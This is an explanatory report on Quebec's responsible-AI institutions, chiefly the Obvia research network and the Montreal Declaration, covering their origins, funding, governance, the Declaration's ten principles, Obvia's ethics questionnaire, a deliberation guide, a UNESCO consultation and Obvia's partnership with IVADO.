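# Obvia, the Montreal Declaration and Quebec's institutions for responsible AI

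## What are Obvia, the Montreal Declaration and the institutions around them?

Obvia is a network of researchers in Quebec who study the effects of artificial intelligence and digital technology on society. It has an office and a budget, and it gives grants to researchers. The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ethical principles that anyone may sign. Université de Montréal drew it up after consulting several hundred citizens, experts and stakeholders. Obvia and the Declaration became public one day apart, on 3 and 4 December 2018.

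Four other Quebec organisations do related work on AI. Mila is a machine learning research institute. IVADO is a research consortium that also passes its results on to companies and public bodies. Algora Lab is an AI ethics laboratory, and CEIMIA is a centre of expertise that supports an intergovernmental partnership. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the provincial research funder, finances Obvia and collaborated on the Declaration.

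| Body | Began | Host or founders | Funders and backers | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvia | Announced 2018, active from 2019 | Université Laval, Quebec City | FRQ | Research on the societal effects of AI and digital technology |
| Montreal Declaration | Drafting from 2017, final text 2018 | Université de Montréal | Université de Montréal, with the FRQ | Ethical principles for voluntary signature |
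| Mila | 1993 | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal | Federal AI strategy, company partners | Machine learning research |
| IVADO | 2016 | Université de Montréal, HEC Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal | Governments of Canada and Quebec | Research, training and knowledge transfer |
| Algora Lab | 2019 | Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Université de Montréal | – | AI ethics and public deliberation |
| CEIMIA | 2020 | Independent non-profit, Montreal | Government of Quebec, among others | Applied projects in responsible AI |

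### Obvia

In May 2018 Quebec's chief scientist, Rémi Quirion, and the FRQ, then three separate funds, called for proposals to run an observatory. Université Laval responded as leader of a coalition of universities, colleges, research centres, companies and public bodies. According to the university's launch statement, *International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies* (2018), the FRQ committed $7.5 million over five years (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Nearly 160 researchers were to take part under Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who also directed an institute of applied ethics.

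The network was first called OIISIAN, the initials of its French name, and older texts write its current name as OBVIA. Obvia gives 2019 as its founding year, presumably because its research funding began then, so sources differ on the year.

In the autumn of 2023, the FRQ renewed Obvia's mandate and doubled its funding to $15 million for 2023 to 2028, according to Université Laval's news service, ULaval nouvelles. That averages $3 million a year, which has to cover new research teams, support for students and early-career researchers, the transfer of results to people who can use them, and work on digital literacy and public debate.

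Obvia's internal rules, the *Règles de régie interne* (2024), define it as an association under Quebec's Civil Code, so it is not a legal person. The FRQ's grant letter serves as an agreement with Université Laval, the managing institution, which houses the coordination centre and accounts to the funders on the network's behalf. The grant letter prevails where it conflicts with the rules. If the grant ends for any reason, the association must stop calling itself Obvia unless Université Laval agrees otherwise in writing.

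The same rules define Obvia's mission as identifying the societal issues that AI and digital technology raise and contributing to solutions that put living beings and the biosphere at the centre. Obvia funds and connects researchers, trains students, and works with governments, companies and civil society on how to govern the technology. Its objectives don't include regulating or certifying anything, and it exerts its influence through research and advice.

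Obvia organises its research in seven themes, which it calls axes:

- arts, media and cultural diversity
- digital sobriety (restraint in the use of digital resources) and the socio-ecological transition
- ethics, governance and democracy
- education and empowerment
- Industry 4.0 (the connected, automated factory), work and employment
- law, cyberjustice and cybersecurity
- sustainable health

Ethics in the narrow sense is only one of Obvia's seven axes. Much of what Obvia supports is social science about particular workplaces, schools and hospitals. In September 2026, for instance, a doctoral student at the business school HEC Montréal received an Obvia scholarship to study how AI affects managers. The scholarship is worth $25,000 for one year, and she can renew it twice, according to the school's *Kaotar Fakih* (2026).

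The network has 23 member institutions. Twelve are universities or university-level schools, and eleven are colleges, most of them cégeps, the public colleges that Quebec students attend between secondary school and university. The network started with 18 members, according to Langlois's slides from the Scientifique en chef du Québec, *Observatoire sur les impacts sociaux de l'IA et du numérique* (2023). Obvia reported that the total rose from 20 to 23 when Université TÉLUQ, Collège de Maisonneuve and Cégep André-Laurendeau joined as a group.

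Sources differ on the number of individual researchers in the network. Saba and Langlois (2025), in *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, a brief to the federal government, put it at more than 290. Obvia's English home page, *The International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies*, lists "over 240". Obvia's rules provide for four categories of research member, and the two counts may include different categories. One of them may also be out of date. Even by the lower figure, the network has grown by half since 2018.

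Langlois has been executive director from the beginning. In 2025 she left for a year at Korea University in Seoul, and Obvia made Tania Saba interim head. Saba, a professor of industrial relations at Université de Montréal, was already Obvia's scientific director for equity, diversity and inclusion. Langlois kept her title while away. She used it in the October 2025 brief, and Obvia used it when reporting on her part in a standards summit in Seoul that December. Her year abroad should have ended in the second half of 2026, and Obvia seems to have announced no permanent successor.

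The director runs the network with seven scientific directors, who together form the executive committee. A scientific committee is responsible for the axes. The steering committee, which approves the rules, consists mainly of delegates from member institutions and partner organisations. Louise Blais, a former Canadian ambassador to the United Nations, became its chair for the 2024–2028 term, according to Obvia.

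### The Montreal Declaration

The Declaration consists of a preamble and ten principles. People and organisations sign it voluntarily, and a signature creates no legal duty. The text on the project's site, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has three aims: to provide an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum for discussion. In brief, the ten principles are these:

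1. Well-being: AI must allow the well-being of all sentient beings to grow.
2. Autonomy: AI must respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives and surroundings.
3. Privacy and intimacy: neither AI nor the systems that gather and store data may intrude on them.
4. Solidarity: AI must be compatible with the bonds among people and between generations.
5. Democratic participation: AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and open to democratic scrutiny, debate and control.
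6. Equity: AI must contribute to a just and equitable society.
7. Diversity and inclusion: AI must not narrow people's choice of how to live or what to experience.
8. Prudence: everyone involved in developing AI must anticipate its harmful effects as far as possible and act to avoid them.
9. Responsibility: AI must not lessen the responsibility of human beings for decisions.
10. Sustainable development: the development and use of AI must be environmentally sustainable.

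The principles are broad and can conflict. A hospital that wants more patient data to improve care can appeal to well-being, while a patient who refuses can appeal to privacy. The preamble calls for a coherent reading of the principles that takes account of the social, cultural, political and legal setting, but it gives no formula for resolving such conflicts, which makes the Declaration easier to sign but harder to apply as a test.

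Université de Montréal calls the drafting method co-construction: experts write a first version, citizens and stakeholders comment on it, and it is revised in response. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, led the committee that developed the Declaration, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design there, led the deliberation with citizens. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, a group of specialists in ethics, law, public policy and AI first proposed seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The team then held 15 deliberation workshops over three months, with more than 500 participants.

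A workshop began with an introduction to AI, the ethical questions it raises and what the organisers expected of the participants. Groups of five to eight then worked with a facilitator to discuss a fictional case set in 2025, drawn from education, health, justice, work or the "smart city". Finally, each group had to turn its concerns into recommendations for Quebec.

In one health case, a robot named Vigilo looks after Soline, an elderly woman with dementia. It prepares her pills and talks with her, and her family can check every exchange at any time. Participants asked whether the robot's presence would relieve family and medical staff of their responsibility, and whether Soline would really want her relatives to know everything about her. One proposal from the health discussions was for research programmes to encourage open-source algorithms, to lower costs and increase transparency. In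 an education case, an AI assistant detects children with learning disabilities. The group worried that this profile might stay with a child for the rest of their schooling, and called for digital literacy training for professionals, students and parents.

Five of the seven starting values (well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility) have an obvious successor among the ten principles. Equity roughly replaces justice. Solidarity, inclusion, prudence and sustainability are new headings. Knowledge is no longer a heading, though it partly survives in the fifth principle's requirement that systems be intelligible. The text did change, but it is less clear how much of the change came from ordinary citizens. The figure of 500 also includes experts and stakeholders, and the team also ran online surveys, took written proposals and held further events in the autumn of 2018. The university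 hoped the process would produce recommendations with "strong democratic legitimacy", but judging whether it did requires a breakdown of participants that the total does not provide.

The *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* is the project's long account of the process. It also contains eight public policy recommendations, which are separate from the Declaration's ten principles.

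### Mila, IVADO and Algora Lab

Mila is the oldest of these bodies. Yoshua Bengio, who later won the Turing Award for helping develop deep learning, founded it at Université de Montréal in 1993 as a computer science laboratory. It took its present form in 2017 as a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University, with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. By 2022 it had about 1,000 students and researchers and 100 faculty members. Mila is one of three institutes in Canada's federal AI strategy, alongside Amii in Alberta and the Vector Institute in Toronto. It works mostly on machine learning itself, but also studies AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and AI governance.

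IVADO draws on many of the same universities as Obvia but has a broader remit. Université de Montréal, HEC Montréal and Polytechnique Montréal set it up in 2016, and Université Laval and McGill are partners in the consortium, according to India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal*. It funds research on data and AI, offers courses and helps companies and other organisations apply the results. Its R3AI project, on "robust, reasoning and responsible" AI, has more than $124 million in federal funding, as reported in CNW's *Le gouvernement du Canada investit dans la recherche sur l'utilisation responsable*. That is more than five times the FRQ's two grants to Obvia combined. IVADO also uses the phrase "responsible AI", but for a programme that includes building AI systems and spreading their adoption as well as studying their effects.

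Dilhac founded his laboratory, Algora Lab, in 2019, the year after the Declaration came out, to work on the ethics of AI and on public deliberation.

### CEIMIA and the Global Partnership on AI

CEIMIA, the Montreal International Centre of Expertise in Artificial Intelligence, grew out of a diplomatic initiative. Canada and France proposed an international partnership on AI around the G7 summit of 2018, and fifteen founding members launched it in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). CEIMIA supported its working groups on responsible AI and data governance, while a counterpart centre in Paris supported those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Quebec's government considers its support for CEIMIA and Obvia part of its international role in responsible AI, according to CNW's *Consolider l'écosystème québécois de l'intelligence artificielle*.

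CEIMIA has a stronger legal structure than Obvia because it is a non-profit organisation with its own board of directors and members. It also has a different role, which is to put together, finance and manage applied projects. CEIMIA's undated *About us* profile lists 17 projects under way, $7 million invested in projects and 15 member organisations.

Both CEIMIA and the partnership still exist in 2026. GPAI grew to 29 members, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body of mostly rich countries, hosts it and provides its secretariat. Obvia's *Simuvaction on AI*, a report on a diplomatic simulation for students, lists a CEIMIA manager as head of the "Montreal Hub of the International Network of Centres", which suggests that the original pair of centres has grown into a wider network. In November 2026, CEIMIA also joined IVADO and the sustainability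 organisation Future Earth Canada in proposing 48 good practices for organisations that buy AI systems (IVADO, 2026).

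## How is Obvia connected to the Montreal Declaration?

Obvia and the Declaration came out of the same planning by the FRQ and Université de Montréal in 2017 and 2018. In its first years, Obvia called the Declaration its ethics charter. Obvia's current rules and mission statement don't mention the Declaration, but it still distributes a questionnaire that three of its researchers based on the Declaration's ten principles.

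### A shared origin

On 2 and 3 November 2017, the FRQ, Université de Montréal and the Palais des congrès, Montreal's convention centre, held a forum on the socially responsible development of AI. More than 400 people attended. Rémi Quirion wrote in the 2017–2018 annual report of the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2018) that the forum had laid the foundations of the Declaration. The university began the co-construction of the Declaration on the forum's second day, according to Déclaration de Montréal's *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018).

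Quirion also wrote that Quebec needed to bring together the people working on responsible AI, and that the FRQ had proposed an observatory to do this. On 27 March 2018 the FRQ and Université de Montréal held a workshop on the idea. Nearly 100 people came, from all of Quebec's universities and from ministries, civil society organisations and the AI sector. They discussed what the observatory should do, how to govern and fund it, and which issues it should take up first.

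The organisers' announcement, the Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* (2018), describes this workshop as a sequel to the November forum and as part of the momentum created by the drafting of the Declaration. Anne-Marie Savoie, Université de Montréal's press contact for the workshop, was coordinating the work on the Declaration, and the *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* lists her as a contributor. The organisers also intended to take account of a new international AI organisation, for which Quebec's latest budget had set aside $5 million.

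The FRQ and Quebec's economy ministry issued the call for proposals in May 2018, and the bid led by Université Laval won. It is unclear whether there were other bids. François Laviolette, who directed a data research centre that was a partner in the project, told Université Laval's news service he was pleased that the university's bid had been "retenue" (selected), which suggests a competition. However, Laval's announcements mention no other bidder, and there seems to be no public record of a rival bid. The most obvious competitors, Université de Montréal, McGill, HEC Montréal, Polytechnique Montréal and Université de Sherbrooke, had all joined Laval's project. Close to 90 research centres were involved, according to CIRANO (2018), a research centre that was also a partner.

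Laval was supposed to run the observatory for five years and then take turns with the other institutions. Laval was still the managing institution in the rules of November 2024, so the rotation had not happened by then.

Quirion announced the observatory on 3 December 2018, at a Montreal forum called "Faire face à l'IA" ("Facing AI"). Université de Montréal unveiled the Declaration the next day. The FRQ had issued its call for the observatory about seven months before the final text of the Declaration came out, so Obvia is better described as a related initiative than as a product of the Declaration.

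### From ethics charter to silence

Quirion made the strongest promise about the link on 4 December. Université de Montréal's *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), the press release for the Declaration, quotes him as saying that the new observatory would "most certainly be based on the principles contained in the Declaration". He spoke as head of the funding body, before the observatory had begun its work. Its director, Lyse Langlois, made a more modest claim, telling Université Laval's news service that the text would guide the network's thinking and research. The official press release, Université Laval's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018), doesn't mention the Declaration.

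Obvia then went further than Langlois had. The mission and values section of its *Rapport annuel 2019-2020* (2020) calls the Declaration "la charte éthique de l'OBVIA" (Obvia's ethics charter). This is the most formal tie between the two on record, but the statement includes no procedure for applying the charter, such as a test that research projects must pass or a person to handle complaints.

The internal rules that Obvia's steering committee approved on 26 November 2024 do not mention the Declaration. They require partnerships to follow an ethics charter, but this charter was written for partnerships and is separate from the Declaration. Committee members must respect the law, the FRQ's grant letter and the rules themselves. The grant letter, which Obvia gives to any member who asks for it, could contain an obligation to follow the Declaration, but nothing in the rules suggests that it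 does.

Obvia's current mission statement doesn't name the Declaration either, though the two have some ideas in common. The statement's concern for living beings and the biosphere is close to the Declaration's principles on the well-being of all sentient beings and on sustainable development. The rules also call for one of the scientific directors to promote "coconstruction" between researchers and the public. Many organisations working on responsible AI use similar language, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a continuing commitment. Obvia seems never to have announced that it was dropping its charter, but the 2020 wording does not appear in the documents that now govern the network.

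### Is Obvia the organisation that the Declaration called for?

In brief, the eight policy recommendations that accompany the Declaration are:

1. an organisation for independent citizen scrutiny and consultation
2. a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems
3. education that helps citizens understand digital technology and take an active part in a digital society
4. a rethinking of the training of people who design, develop or use AI, with more ethics and more disciplines
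5. a strategy for inclusive AI that prevents bias and discrimination
6. protection of democracy against political manipulation and profiling
7. a model of international development that doesn't exploit low- and middle-income countries
8. a public and private strategy to make AI environmentally sustainable

The first recommendation sounds much like Obvia, which the FRQ had announced the day before. Obvia fits the recommendation's text, which, as given in *Developing AI in a responsible way*, calls only for an organisation dedicated to examining and researching the uses and social impacts of digital technology and AI. But it falls short of the title, which calls for independent scrutiny and consultation by citizens.

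In its first call for research projects, Obvia gave three interdisciplinary teams nearly $160,000 each over three years. It has since published at least two general reviews of the effects of AI. The second, *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle*, covers the subject axis by axis.

Obvia has also examined particular uses of AI. From November 2019, its researchers helped the Secrétariat du Conseil du trésor, a central body of Quebec's government, prepare a strategy for introducing AI into public administration. In March 2020, with a special grant from the FRQ, Obvia set up a committee of experts to study the AI systems and digital tools that governments were using against COVID-19.

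The fifth principle of Déclaration de Montréal (2018), on democratic participation, gives an idea of what scrutiny by citizens would involve. It requires that public authorities and relevant stakeholders always have access to the code of public and private algorithms so that they can check it. Under the same principle, citizens should also be able to deliberate on the aims, social parameters and limits of public AI systems that greatly affect their lives.

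Obvia's rules give it no power to demand code from a company or a ministry, so a researcher who wants to study a system depends on the owner's cooperation or on what is already public. The rules also don't create a permanent citizens' panel, and the main committees meet behind closed doors unless they decide otherwise. However, one scientific director is responsible for involving citizens and community organisations in research. *Un an après l'arrivée de ChatGPT*, Obvia's report on generative AI, recommended that citizens help to judge whether AI systems are socially acceptable and to steer their development. The Declaration had made a similar recommendation about five years earlier, but this one was Obvia's own.

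Obvia has therefore taken on the research half of the first recommendation. It has also contributed to particular consultation projects, but citizens can't bring it a complaint about an algorithm and expect an answer.

### The principles as a questionnaire

The clearest case of Obvia putting the Declaration to work is a questionnaire for people who design, run or manage AI systems. Its French name is *grille de réflexivité*, or reflexivity grid. Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021), in *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, built it after an organisation, which they don't name, commissioned Obvia to develop a tool related to the Declaration. They also surveyed researchers and took comments on earlier versions from the client's employees. ("AIS" stands for artificial intelligence systems.)

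The grid has 41 questions, grouped under the ten principles. Privacy has the most, with seven, while equity, diversity, responsibility and sustainable development have three each. For each question, the team picks one of six answers: "a lot", "somewhat", "very little", "no", "don't know" or "not applicable". It then explains its evaluation and proposes measures to improve the system. The answers don't add up to a score, and there is no pass mark.

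In the workshop case of the school assistant, a profile of a child's learning disabilities might follow the child for years. The seventh principle, on diversity, addresses this danger by requiring AI systems to avoid locking people into a user profile or fixing their identity based on past data. It mentions education as an area of particular concern.

The grid turns this clause into a question: "Can your AIS pigeonhole clients or users into user profiles or stereotypes?" Suppose the assistant labels a child at age seven and every later teacher sees the label. The team should then answer "a lot" and must suggest a way to reduce the risk. It might decide that a label expires at the end of each school year unless a specialist reassesses the child and confirms it. The database would then need an expiry date for each label, the software would need a confirmation step, and next year's teacher would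 see only confirmed labels.

Other questions in the grid complicate the choice. One, under privacy, is whether users can modify or delete their personal data at any time without the team's help. A delete button for parents would allow this, but using it might also end the child's support, which matters under well-being. The team has to settle this conflict itself. This is faithful to the Declaration, which doesn't rank its principles and allows one to carry more weight than another depending on the circumstances. A second team could therefore answer the same questions and keep the labels for ten years.

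The grid is milder than the Declaration in places. Where the Declaration requires that authorities have access to code, Marchildon and colleagues ask whether the system's operation is "accessible and understandable" to the agencies that audit and inspect it. The grid has no question for some clauses, such as the requirement that chatbot users can easily tell whether they are dealing with a machine or a person. Some omissions make sense, because a design team can't do much about monopolies in the AI market, but it could easily tell users that they are talking to a machine.

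It is hard to know how many teams have used the grid. CHU Sainte-Justine, a Montreal hospital for mothers and children, cites it in a document on AI and health data, but a citation doesn't show that anyone filled it in. Obvia still considers the grid worth having, since it issued an English translation in October 2025, eleven months after approving rules that leave the Declaration out. According to Marchildon and colleagues, the grid is meant to keep evolving with its users' needs, although the English version is presented as a translation of the 2021 text.

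### The Declaration since 2018

Université de Montréal continued to promote the Declaration after the launch. In December 2022, the project team published an activity report on its first four years (Montréal Declaration, 2022), after consulting the Declaration's authors, partners and signatory organisations. The report also set priorities for increasing the Declaration's influence and putting its principles into practice.

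The team then began to fund small projects. In March 2023 it chose two, both led by researchers at Université de Montréal. Through a further call on equity, diversity and inclusion, it gave $13,276 to HAND-AI, a project to improve access to AI for people with disabilities, according to the Montréal Declaration's *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023). Two assistant professors at the same university lead the project. Each of the first three research teams that Obvia funded received about twelve times as much as HAND-AI.

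In 2023, the university and Mila held a summer school on responsible AI and human rights, with about 40 participants from 20 countries, and planned a second for May 2024. That year, the Montreal theatre company Duceppe was also developing a play on responsible AI with the playwright Dominique Leclerc, and the project released a Japanese translation of the Declaration.

Activity on the site then declines. Déclaration de Montréal (2024), a March 2024 study published on the project's French-language site, planned to ask signatory companies and institutions how they took account of the principle of responsibility, and then to look for ways to increase the Declaration's impact. The latest dated entry in the Montréal Declaration's list of news and projects is also from March 2024. In June 2026, the newest item on the home page was the HAND-AI announcement of December 2023.

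The project's site shows no revised text either. In 2018 the Declaration described itself as open and revisable because the technology was expected to change quickly, and it has changed a great deal since. People can still sign, and the Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* listed 306 organisations in 2026. The text is still available, but the project looks dormant, at least in public.

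Obvia has contributed tools and studies to this later work. The Montréal Declaration's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration* lists the reflexivity grid and a guide to public deliberation that Obvia made with Algora Lab. It also lists a 2021 report on AI in finance that Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, produced with Obvia as a partner. Nothing in the project's announcements indicates that Obvia helped run the calls for projects, and the summer school was a venture of Université de Montréal and Mila.

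Obvia has also given others a platform to work on the Declaration. At a day of talks on responsible AI, recorded in Obvia's *Action IA*, Antoine Congost of IVADO spoke about putting the Declaration into practice. Langlois spoke at the same event about what companies could learn from Obvia's first five years of research.

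## Which people and projects link Obvia to Mila, IVADO, Algora Lab and CEIMIA?

Of the four, Obvia has announced a formal partnership only with IVADO. Algora Lab and Obvia produced a guide to public deliberation in 2020, and most of the people who worked on it belonged to both. The main links between Obvia and Mila are the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and a project of Quebec's education ministry. The governments that set up CEIMIA said in 2020 that it would work with Obvia, but there is little sign that the two have worked together since.

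### People with roles in several bodies

Dilhac has held roles in Obvia, the Declaration, Algora Lab and Mila. According to CIFAR's *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, he started the Declaration project in 2017 and chaired its scientific committee. In 2019 he founded Algora Lab and became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila. CIFAR is a Toronto research organisation that appoints these chairs under the federal AI strategy. Dilhac also sits on the federal government's AI advisory council and co-chairs its working group on public awareness.

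Dilhac ran Obvia's Deliberation function. An early profile on the OECD's AI site, *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, lists him as its director, and a later CIFAR profile lists him as co-director. Neither profile gives dates for the post, but he was using an Obvia affiliation by 2020.

Obvia's rules of November 2024 include no such function. It probably disappeared in the autumn of 2023. CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023) reported that the FRQ renewed Obvia's grant at that time and that Obvia presented a new team of scientific co-directors. Other titles changed at about the same time. According to Obvia, Philip Jackson, co-head of research since 2019, became scientific director of research in 2023.

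Dilhac moved to another post. The Emory University Center for Ethics' undated *Speakers/Presenters/Moderators* lists him as Obvia's Director of Governance and International Collaboration. Under the 2024 rules, this director represents Obvia in international forums on AI governance and supports research partnerships abroad. Obvia's scientific directors are unpaid and serve renewable three-year terms. If Dilhac joined with the 2023 team, his term came up for renewal in 2026.

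Obvia's directorate for collaboration with civil society now handles public participation, which was previously the responsibility of Algora Lab's founder. Its director, Karine Gentelet of Université du Québec en Outaouais, co-wrote a report on how to include citizens effectively in decisions about AI (Gentelet and Rurka, in *Élargir les imaginaires démocratiques et renforcer la société civile*). Obvia also held a series of webinars on public participation, which it summarised in *Participation publique dans les projets d'IA et de numérique* (2025). At the April session, a city councillor from Rennes, France, spoke about real cases of citizen dialogue.

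Eight people wrote or contributed to the 2020 deliberation guide. Seven of them, including Dilhac, gave both Obvia and Algora Lab as affiliations, and the eighth, Vincent Mai, gave Algora Lab and Mila. One of the seven, Nathalie Voarino, had also written the 2018 report on the Declaration with Dilhac and Christophe Abrassart. For this project at least, Obvia's Deliberation function and Algora Lab seem to have been much the same team.

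The personal links with IVADO are weaker. Luc Vinet was IVADO's chief executive when it announced its partnership with Obvia in 2021, and in 2023 CIRANO named him among its researchers involved in Obvia's research. That involvement wouldn't by itself have given him a say in how Obvia was run. Antoine Congost, who develops responsible AI projects at IVADO, previously worked on spreading the Declaration and putting it into practice, so his career connects IVADO to the Declaration more than to Obvia.

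### The deliberation guide

Obvia credits the guide *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Dilhac, Mai and colleagues, to its Deliberation function and Algora Lab, in partnership with CIFAR. The Quebec and federal governments, the FRQ and two federal research bodies funded it. Algora Lab signed the Catalan version in Montreal on 23 June 2020 (Algora Lab, 2020).

The guide is for teachers, community representatives, citizens and administrators who want to organise their own discussions of AI. It also gives participants a common vocabulary. The first part explains how AI works, for example by comparing an algorithm to a recipe. The second part covers privacy, discrimination, freedom of choice, systems that nobody can explain, the automation of work and damage to the environment. It also reprints the Declaration's ten principles.

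The last part distinguishes three ways to involve the public. In a consultation, the organisers collect opinions that people already hold. In a deliberation, participants exchange arguments to reach a collective decision, and may change their minds. In co-construction, citizens take part from the first ideas to the finished product.

A school that wants to use AI to detect learning disabilities might consult parents by asking whether they object and counting the answers. In a deliberation, the parents who object would explain why, hear from teachers and other parents, and try to find conditions that everyone could accept. They might agree to let the school use the system only if it deletes each child's profile at the end of the year.

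*Responsible Artificial Intelligence* sets a few rules for such a discussion. Participants are equals and must respect one another. They may not dismiss an opinion offered in good faith without discussing it, and they must openly give arguments for their own. They don't have to reach a consensus, and can record where they agree, where they differ and why.

The guide has two weaknesses as a neutral introduction. It describes the Declaration as "the most comprehensive AI ethics document to date", although Dilhac, one of the guide's editors, had led the work on the Declaration. Its account of the technology is also out of date, because it says AI can do only the specific tasks it was developed for. That isn't true of today's general-purpose language models, so a teacher using the guide now would have to rewrite that part.

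Obvia and Algora Lab also contributed to the Quebec financial regulator's 2021 report on AI in finance, although Congost has credited it to the regulator and Algora Lab without mentioning Obvia.

### The UNESCO consultation of 2020

Algora Lab and Mila used this approach on a larger scale in the summer of 2020, when UNESCO was preparing an international recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO's expert group had published a draft in May with 58 policy recommendations. UNESCO sought comments on the draft through an online survey, regional and national consultations, and a public deliberation, which it asked Algora Lab to run. The sessions took place between 15 July and 10 August, according to Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020).

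Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021), in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA*, describe how a session ran. Eight to ten people met online for two hours and 45 minutes to discuss one theme, such as education or access to data. A local facilitator, whom the team had trained, led the discussion. The group started from an illustrated story about a use of AI in everyday life and then judged the relevant parts of UNESCO's draft by asking three questions:

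- Did the recommendations answer the main ethical questions in the story?
- Did they fit the case?
- Could anyone apply them in that setting?

Participants could suggest different wording or new policies. The facilitator then wrote a summary, and the team encouraged facilitators to report any positions the group couldn't reconcile.

The team held 37 of these workshops, with 287 participants. Another 324 people joined 11 shorter sessions that the team called *délibinaires*, a cross between a deliberation and a webinar. Noiseau and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter format left less time for argument and didn't fully allow people to revise their views or reach a common decision. By the guide's definitions, more than half of the 611 participants therefore took part in something closer to a consultation than a deliberation.

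Participants came from 54 countries but were not representative of the world's population. About 73% had a university degree, and 65% of respondents to a later survey were between 18 and 34. People without an internet connection could not take part. At a session for Indigenous people from several countries, participants criticised UNESCO's consultation as tokenistic, and some thought its agenda and results were already fixed. Noiseau and colleagues accept part of this criticism because UNESCO's experts had written the draft before Indigenous participants could comment on it.

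It is hard to tell how much the sessions changed the final text, which UNESCO published in 2021. Noiseau and colleagues write that their report contributed to the second draft, for example by strengthening its recognition of local circumstances. But a speaker who presented the draft to the Internet Governance Forum said UNESCO also received more than 50,000 online comments (IGF's *OF21 Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020)). The speaker credited the deliberative workshops to Mila.

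Obvia doesn't appear among the organisers or funders. Mila announced in *Global consultation on AI ethics* (2020) that Quebec was giving it $65,000 for the deliberation, including $30,000 from the FRQ, Obvia's main funder. Six of the seven people who wrote the paper on the consultation had given an Obvia affiliation in the deliberation guide, but none of the six did so in the paper.

Obvia contributed indirectly to the consultation, a funded project of Mila and Algora Lab that drew on a publication and several people connected with Obvia. The Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO's Open Dialogue On AI* refers readers to the guide by Obvia and Algora Lab for the method behind the sessions. Dilhac presented the consultation as a way to extend the Declaration's approach internationally.

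### The partnership with IVADO

On 7 October 2021, Obvia and IVADO announced that they were formalising a "strategic academic partnership". They planned to hold joint events, set up research projects that drew on both networks, and pass on the results. In the announcement, IVADO (2021) gave neither a duration nor an overall budget, but did list work that the two had done together since Obvia's founding:

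- $60,000 for postdoctoral training on power, inequality and discrimination in AI
- Humaniteq, a podcast about AI and humanity, with the FRQ
- Avant Garde, a professional development programme for 45 young leaders
- a summer school in organisational ethics

The $60,000 was for this earlier work, so it doesn't show how much new money the agreement brought. The partners were also working with Quebec's agriculture ministry to encourage responsible use of AI in the food sector. They were preparing two more projects, a guide to organising inclusive events and a competition for master's students on how power and discrimination in AI affect Indigenous people.

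IVADO also co-funds postdoctoral fellowships at Obvia. In an undated notice, Obvia announced two new winners, who would each receive $50,000. It is unclear how much of this IVADO pays, but even the full $100,000 would be tiny beside its federal funding. Still, the partnership has had some substance, because a fellowship can pay for research on a question that neither body would otherwise have studied.

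ADOR.IA is the most practical of the joint projects. Obvia and IVADO run it with SEMLA, a group at Polytechnique Montréal that works on software engineering for machine learning. It is meant to help organisations that can't easily afford their own specialists, especially start-ups and small companies. The partners selected six projects from organisations that wanted to introduce chatbots.

ADOR.IA begins with a day of training. Experts in organisational ethics, law, data governance and the day-to-day operation of machine learning systems then help each organisation decide which problems to tackle first. They use existing tools, including the OECD's framework for AI and Obvia's reflexivity grid. The partners intend to publish their methods and results so that other companies can use them.

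Obvia and IVADO have good reason to work together, since neither the social scientists nor the engineers could do the whole job alone. For instance, a company that wants a chatbot for customer complaints might think first about the accuracy of the answers. A lawyer could point out that customers will type in personal information, an engineer could work out how long the system needs to keep it, and an ethicist might ask how an upset customer can reach a human being. When Barbara Decelle of IVADO presented ADOR.IA in June 2024, she described the plan but gave no results from the six chatbots.

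### The industry day of June 2024

Decelle was speaking at an industry day that Obvia held on 4 June 2024 at Ubisoft La Forge, the Montreal research unit of the video game company Ubisoft. Nearly 100 people attended. Obvia's directorate for collaboration with industry organised the day with Ubisoft La Forge, the FRQ and the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec. IVADO supplied two speakers but wasn't one of the organisers.

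Congost, the other speaker from IVADO, reported that most signatory organisations still considered the Declaration relevant and that many used it as a general ethics charter. He said it also helped their reputation, which made it easier to attract staff, funding and partners. But few had seen any change inside their organisation. Some found the principles too theoretical, and there was a perceived conflict between ethics and competitiveness.

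These findings weaken the case for relying on signatures alone. An organisation can improve its reputation by signing, even if it changes nothing afterwards. Congost recommended training, practical tools and stronger incentives, such as clear regulation or certification. Of these, Obvia can supply only the training and tools.

In another talk, Pierrich Plusquellec, who directs Obvia's work with industry, described how the principles had affected a product. In 2019 he co-founded EmoScienS, whose software reads users' facial expressions while they sit at a screen and shows them the emotions it detects. He said the company had consulted Obvia researchers early on and drawn on the Declaration. It decided to store no images and to let users switch the software on and off. These are real safeguards, although the account comes from Plusquellec himself, speaking at an event his directorate had organised.

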